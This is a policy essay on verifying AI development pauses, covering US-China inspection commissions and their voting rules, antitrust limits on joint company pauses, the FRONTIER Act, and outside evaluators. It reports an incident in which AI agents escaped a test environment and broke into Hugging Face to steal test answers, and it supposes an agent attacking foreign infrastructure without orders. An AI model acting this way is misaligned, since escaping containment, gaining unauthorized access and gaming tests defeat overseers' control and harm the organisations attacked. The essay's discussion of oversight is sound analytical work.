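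Inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres and could question employees. They could also read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja point out that companies already save records of experiments, and that most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could have AI agents search this material for signs of a violation and then examine any suspected violations themselves.

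This would allow much finer limits than counting operations would. For instance, inspectors could look at the jobs using the most compute to see whether AI systems were designing their own successors. They could check how much a model had improved in post-training, the training that follows the main run, and permit such training for medicine or safety but not for other abilities. They could also confirm that a data centre was equipped only to run existing models.

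Choussat and Khoja expect the objection that inspection would give a company's secrets to a rival power. They answer that those secrets already leak through employees, hackers and compromised equipment, and that a determined state could steal most of them anyway. Their answer is only partly convincing, because spies get some of what they look for, at some risk, and a company can improve its defences against them. Under whole-lab inspection, the company would have to give a rival's officials continuous access to its code.

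The proposal also has no procedure for disputes. If American inspectors in Shenzhen decide that an experiment is forbidden research and the company says it is permitted safety work, the inspectors can report this to Washington, but there is no commission to hear the company's answer, no vote and no deadline. If a country refuses or later withdraws access, Choussat and Khoja suggest that the other could slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of important suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These responses are drastic for a dispute that may be about the purpose of an experiment.

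The plan's great advantage is that inspectors would already be on site when something suspicious happened. Like the American team that lived at the Votkinsk missile plant, they would not need anyone's approval for each day's work. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the nuclear inspections that Washington and Moscow kept up for more than two decades, but those inspectors only counted covered warheads. The proposed inspections would be more intrusive, closer to letting Soviet officials read the mail at an American weapons laboratory.

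### The arms control record and automatic triggers

The Uppsala University data used by Chennery and colleagues give some support to both direct and institutional inspection. Rivals in two-party agreements nearly always inspected each other, but institutions handled most challenge cases. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected one another in 53% of arrangements, a body created by the treaty inspected them in 26%, and an existing outside body in 21%. Institutional inspectors tended to have access to wider areas, whereas the parties' own inspectors concentrated on particular items. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with two-party agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate for later.

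In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on the same data but favour a new international organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They note that institutions have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other directly.

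Under the proposal, certain anomalies would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. The rationale is that governments avoid requesting one when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, so verification should not depend on a government's willingness to make an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure, which has never been used, supports this argument. An automatic trigger could make a request almost certain for any violation that the monitoring network detects.

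The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the network monitors 500 data centres, one of which is violating the agreement. If it has a 90% chance of flagging that site over a year and a 2% chance of flagging each compliant site, it will produce about ten false alarms for every 0.9 true ones. Any given alarm has only about an 8% chance of being real. Eleven inspections a year might be acceptable, particularly if everyone understood that most would find nothing. But governments would have to agree on how sensitive the alarm should be, and would bargain over it as fiercely as they once did over seismic criteria at Geneva. Hidden sites with no monitoring equipment might not trigger an alarm at all.

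American and Chinese researchers have begun working on some of this together. In late November, twelve authors from the two countries and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how to turn general goals into specific claims that inspectors could check. It considers verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and ways for the two countries to develop methods that both trust. It presents this as preparation for more capable AI, and accepts that some of the methods are much less mature than others. Joint research of this kind is modest, but both governments would more readily accept a method that engineers from both countries have tried to defeat.

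### A thirteen-member commission

Suppose the two governments created a commission with five American nominees, five Chinese nominees and three neutral members, and an inspection went ahead unless at least ten of the thirteen voted to refuse it. Ten is the smallest number that meets the three-quarters majority needed for refusal under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but here the inspected party would start with five votes from its own nominees.

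| Votes needed to refuse | Blocking group | What the inspected party needs besides its own five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7 | two neutrals |
| 8 | 6 | all three neutrals |
| 9 | 5 | all three neutrals and one of its rival's nominees |
| 10 | 4 | all three neutrals and two of its rival's nominees |

If refusing an inspection takes ten votes, the requesting party's five nominees can guarantee one even if one of them changes sides. The three neutrals would have real influence only over how much the inspectors may see. Seven votes would be enough to limit access, so the inspected party would need two of the neutrals. If the commission does not decide in time, the inspectors would get the standard access set out in the agreement.

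| Hours after the request | What must have happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | the inspected party knows the location and must preserve its records |
| 12 | voting on refusal has closed |
| 20 | voting on limits to access has closed |
| 24 | the team is inside |

If the United States suspected a secret training run at a Chinese data centre, all five Chinese nominees might vote to refuse the inspection, and the three neutrals might join them because they found the evidence weak. Refusal takes ten votes, so the inspection would go ahead despite their eight. China could then ask to keep users' data and the model itself out of view, and this limit would pass if two neutrals and the five Chinese nominees voted for it. The inspectors could still count chips, read power meters and compare the register of jobs with the time available, which might be enough to rule out a large training run.

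These rules also discourage a boycott. Members who stay away cannot help refuse an inspection. If the neutral seats are empty, the inspected party could not limit access, and to refuse the inspection it would need the votes of all five of its own nominees and five of its rival's. Each government therefore has a reason to help appoint neutrals before anyone asks to inspect its own sites. The drawback is that requests are easy to make, so without a yearly quota, either side could use them to disrupt its rival's companies.

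### Evidence, secrets and hidden chips

A company can delete its records in minutes, so a 24-hour deadline is far too long to protect them. An erased log may leave no trace, unlike uranium, which leaves particles in the drains. The commission would need copies of the records that were made before anyone requested an inspection and that the hosts could not alter, along with independent readings of power use. The agreement could also treat missing records as a violation in itself, which would deter simple deletion. But a careful cheat would forge the records, and Baker and colleagues consider the equipment that might expose a forgery not yet ready. Inspectors stationed permanently inside a company would have a better chance of noticing one.

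Theft of secrets is a greater danger than in most earlier agreements because a trained model, unlike a warhead, consists of numbers in files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training facility. The thirteen-member commission's second vote would add some protection, since two of the three neutral members could keep the model out of view. But a government might not let those three decide whether its rival's inspectors see its most valuable software. It could insist that some material stay permanently off limits, which would make that material the obvious place to hide a violation.

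Hidden sites are the hardest problem. Choussat and Khoja would count the chips that manufacturers have sold, subtract those at declared sites, and look for the rest using satellite images and electricity data. The count would have to include a lot of hardware outside China. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas data centres by the end of 2027 and get another 7% from smuggled chips. New American restrictions target both sources.

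If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, for example, 7% would be 70,000 chips. At half speed they could reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours, so even a small error in the count could conceal a serious violation. A commission of two governments also has no right to enter a data centre in a third country. To allow inspection of the rented chips, the host countries would have to consent in advance, as they did for missile bases under the INF Treaty. The refusal vote would help only once someone had identified a site to inspect.

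### Finding inspectors and facing refusal

Most of the people best able to recognise a forbidden AI experiment work for companies that run similar ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also warn that inspection methods would need constant revision because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

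The need for both governments' approval would shrink the pool further. If 300 qualified people were willing to serve and each government independently cleared half of them, only 75 would be acceptable to both. If each country faced 20 inspections a year by teams of ten, each person would have to join about five. That is manageable, though hard to arrange at 24 hours' notice. But the governments' choices would probably not be independent. If each rejected mainly the people the other trusted, almost nobody might be left. AI tools could do some of the reading if both sides trusted them.

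No voting rule can force a host to admit an inspection team. The agreement could, however, make refusal unambiguous by stating that a host that has not admitted the team by hour 24 is in breach, with no vote needed. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide, as they have in nuclear non-proliferation. Russia's refusal to admit inspectors under New START was easy to identify as a violation, but identifying it did not get inspectors back into Russian bases.

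The penalty would then depend on what each country could do to the other. Washington could cut off chip sales, but it has already used much of this threat. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the second-tier H200 was the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few. Beijing could restore its suspended curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, which would hurt chipmakers and the defence industry. Either response would take time to affect a rival that already had the chips it needed.

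*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country six months behind the leader would need to catch up in secret if both stopped improving their most advanced AI. At first the follower would need 12 months, because it had been getting most of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that source fades as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so after two years of the pause the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

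In Gan's model, an agreement is worth keeping as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperation. The faster the follower could catch up, the more monitoring is needed. The cost becomes too high once the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months, a point reached about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to almost 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in only 4.4 months even at the beginning. These figures come from assumed values and one illustrative scenario, so they are more useful for seeing which factors matter than for predicting how long a real pause would last.

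On Gan's timescale, whether inspectors arrive after one day or five makes little difference to the race, though it may matter a great deal for the evidence. Long disputes are much more serious. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors away from two suspected sites for more than six months, and a delay that long would use up nearly all of Gan's critical period. A fixed deadline therefore matters mainly because it stops one delay from leading to another.

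### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have good reasons to think that all of this misses the main difficulty. A state that controls a data centre can fake its workloads or extract the keys that identify its chips, and the technology for checking chips without exposing secrets is not ready. Choussat and Khoja accept these technical points but reply that human inspectors with enough access do not need the technology. However, giving inspectors more access puts more secrets at risk. AI companies' secrets seem a particularly clear case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security. Gan's model includes the money and labour that monitoring takes but leaves out this security risk, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

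Sceptics can also argue that the gain from cheating is too large for penalties to deter it. If the commission lets every inspection go ahead and inspectors find a violation half the time, the penalty must exceed the gain to deter cheating. Export controls might outweigh the benefit of a slightly better model, but they are unlikely to outweigh a lasting military lead.

Supporters answer that a secret lead would be worth much less if the AI behind it might escape its makers' control. A government that believed this would want to stop its own laboratories as well as its rival's and have less reason to cheat. The disagreement depends largely on how dangerous the two governments think advanced AI is. At present, the sceptics have the stronger case on politics. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,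 an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to talk. After Trump hosted Xi in Washington on 25 September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

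The channel could be useful if, for example, one country's AI agent broke into the other's infrastructure without orders and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that this was not an attack. In comments reported by The Straits Times before the next summit, the investor Stephen Wu asked how the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Such a channel lets one government tell the other what happened, but does not give either government the right to verify what it is told.

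Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said the dialogue's next exchange would take place by November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press reports of the meeting describe no formal session of the dialogue. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

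The next day Bessent announced a further understanding, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding was not in any written statement from the talks, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be very difficult to verify, since a data centre's power use does not show whether an officer approved a strike. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

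## Checking the safety commitments of rival AI companies

The American and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk, but some American AI companies say they might slow down if they could verify that their competitors were doing the same. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

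On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, though it did not yet call for a slowdown. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want a neutral verifier with government backing, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

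For now, each company judges its own safety commitments. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic chose when the delay began and will choose when it ends. That is reasonable for a voluntary delay, but it gives OpenAI or Google little reason to wait as well.

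### How companies differ from states

A company that shuts out inspectors can face fines and a court order. Nobody could impose either on Russia when it closed its missile bases to inspectors in 2022. A government can also appoint the inspectors itself, so rival companies don't have to agree on them. This removes much of the reason for a joint verification body, at least among companies in the same country.

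Companies share the fear that inspectors will learn too much. An engineer who saw how a competitor trained a model could use the method without leaving a trace. But companies can hire outside professionals to do the checking, bind them to secrecy by contract, and sue them if they leak information.

Unlike hostile states, which seldom conspire to hide each other's violations, companies may also be too friendly with one another, because competitors can all profit from a lenient standard or a slower race. Agreements between competitors therefore draw suspicion under American law, even when the companies say the purpose is safety.

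### Whether a joint pause would be legal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

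Felstead's analysis uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They all resume work once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

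| Version | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
| --- | --- |
| each company decides for itself whether to pause | low, because there is no agreement |
| each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| the companies sign a formal agreement to pause | high, because a court might condemn it outright |

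The duties to notify, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible also prove that an agreement exists, which is a problem for a joint verification body. A record of how each company's nominee voted would be excellent evidence for anyone suing the companies.

Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept a safety argument for the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient toward a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but company lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the proven loss.

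Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and are lawful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies should have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases only as a consequence. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down from agreeing to do safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. On this view, companies can share testing fairly safely under antitrust law, but cannot safely agree to a binding joint pause.

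AI companies that set a shared safety standard could treat it as the most any of them needs to do. In a similar case, European regulators fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers filed the first lawsuit, accusing the companies of making an illegal deal (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They may struggle to prove that an exchange of public statements was an agreement. They would not have this problem if the companies had set up a joint commission.

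Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

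### Auditors the companies choose

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, and bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A committee of independent directors on the company's own board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

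The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Each company picks its own auditor. The auditing clause does not list anything the company must show the auditor or require the auditor to publish. If the auditor and the managers disagree, the company's own directors decide. A competitor cannot demand an inspection or see the results, so the accord does little to assure one company that another is keeping its word. But the accord is much easier to defend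 under antitrust law than a joint pause, since each company deals with its auditor separately.

### A licensed verifier and an emergency order

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would apply its strictest checks to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The company would choose its verifier, but the department could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or did poor work.

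The verifier has a right to timely access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems. The company may set narrowly tailored security rules to protect its secrets, but the verifier must describe any significant limit on access in its report. This is close to managed access under the chemical weapons treaty, except that a court can enforce it. A company that refuses access can be fined up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general can ask a judge to order compliance. A company just above the revenue threshold would take in about $4.6 million a day, so the court order is probably the stronger threat.

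The verifier reports to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any failings, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether the plan is good enough. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and the order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The first order lasts at most 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. The company can bring only constitutional claims to court until a final order replaces the first one. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

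Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would instead put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

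The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill differ much as a refusal vote differs from an approval vote. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model stays suspended while the company argues its case. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to win in court before it can suspend a model, so a slow court helps the company. The draft protects better against a vindictive or careless official, and the FRONTIER Act protects better against a dangerous model.

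### An industry body or a federal agency

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body funded by the AI industry and modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, it would begin with voluntary reviews before release and could later decide which models may enter the market. It could probably pay well enough to recruit people who understand the models, but it would depend financially on the companies it reviews. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all.

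Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government power to block releases. In November he proposed extending that power to training and internal use, subject to a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The extended proposal is tougher than the draft bill that leaked from his company in October.

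His November proposals also come closest to answering Anthropic's three questions from June. A company that trained a more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait would start when the model was finished and end on a fixed date unless a qualified agency extended it. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself, except for safety work.

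Amodei's other main idea is to place outside evaluators permanently inside each company, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and direct access to staff, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unflattering. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the first evaluators had started work by November.

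| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | If the company refuses access | Who settles a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | the company | no stated penalty | the company's own directors |
| FRONTIER Act | the company, from a licensed list | fines and a court order | the Commerce Department, then a court |
| Hassabis's industry body | the body | nothing at first, as reviews are voluntary | the body, under federal oversight |
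| Anthropic's present evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic breaks a public promise | nobody outside Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | the government, directly or by licensing | testing would be mandatory | a government agency |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | no licence needed | no penalty reported | a court, if the government sues |

None of these arrangements has a published voting rule for inspections. Neither the accord nor the FRONTIER Act creates a board to vote on them, and press accounts of Hassabis's plan do not say how its board would decide or how many seats the companies would hold. That omission is serious for an industry body because companies with a majority on the board could use it to protect one another.

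### What companies have let others see

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. Rivals can evidently learn something useful about each other's products without seeing any code, but they cannot use such tests to check whether a company has paused training or is using an unreleased model in its research.

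Access also lasted only as long as the other company allowed it. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

The US government now tests some models before release. Under a voluntary framework that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026, a company can submit a model up to 30 days in advance (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The government had intervened much more forcefully earlier that summer, when Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns. Nolan says these interventions had few rules and little transparency.

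The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided. It investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and published its findings on 26 August, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators in.

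On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied punishing them for their safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. All three fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

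The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company has a right to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a valid rule even when talking to a legitimate evaluator. But if the company alone decides which conversations are permitted, staff may tell the evaluator less than they know. An agreement could set up a protected channel in advance and let someone outside the company rule on alleged leaks. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a right of access to staff but does not specify what an employee may volunteer.

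Money also gives reason to doubt evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator earning $200 million a year from one client has an obvious reason not to lose it. The article also alleges that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has funders with personal ties to Anthropic. A licensing authority could check for such ties, but avoiding them would be harder because the field is small and many people in it have worked together.

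### Would a board of rivals add anything?

Suppose the six companies in the accord each named one member of a board and five neutral members joined them. Any company could request an inspection of another by neutral professionals, and the inspected company's nominee could not vote. Refusing an inspection would take three quarters of all eleven members, or nine votes. Even if the other five companies all voted to refuse, they would need four of the five neutrals to join them, so any two neutrals could ensure that the inspection went ahead.

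An approval vote would be much worse here. The neutrals have only five votes, so if an inspection needed a simple majority of six, the five other companies could block it just by not voting, which they might do if they preferred not to look too closely at one another.

The best argument for such a board is that a regulator may not want to inspect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump has dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", and an official who wants American companies to win a race may be reluctant to investigate the leading company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that suspected a competitor could only try to persuade the Commerce Department to order an extra assessment. If inspections went ahead unless the board voted to refuse them, the company could get one without official permission. Competitors may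 also be better than officials at recognising suspicious signs, such as a sudden improvement that does not fit a company's declared pause.

The board could also start work before Congress passes a law. Legislation may become easier when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the White House might still resist, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

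The board would need a contract among competitors, which could be illegal if it enforced a pause. Companies that declined to join would not be inspected. Amodei has argued that regulation works best because it covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. Smaller developers would have good reason to object to rules written by the largest ones. Competitors would also have a strong motive to abuse inspections. If each of the other five companies could request two inspections a year, one company might face ten, some of them timed to disrupt a product launch.

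Congress could also give a regulator the board's most useful feature by letting any developer request an inspection of another. The Commerce Department would have to carry out the inspection unless it refused in writing within a few days, and a court could review the refusal. Government inspectors or a licensed verifier would conduct the inspection, so no competitor would see the inspected developer's secrets or need a vote. Within the United States, this would be better than a board of rivals because it would bind every large developer and avoid most of the antitrust problem.

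A federal law would still leave out developers in countries where an American court cannot order access. An American company that paused would want to know whether its Chinese competitors had paused too. To check, the two governments would need a joint body or some other agreed means of access to laboratories in each other's countries. Until Congress acts, American companies could try separate contracts with a common auditor, the intermediate version that Felstead considers easier to defend. Each contract would have to give the auditor access that the company could not withdraw if the findings became awkward.
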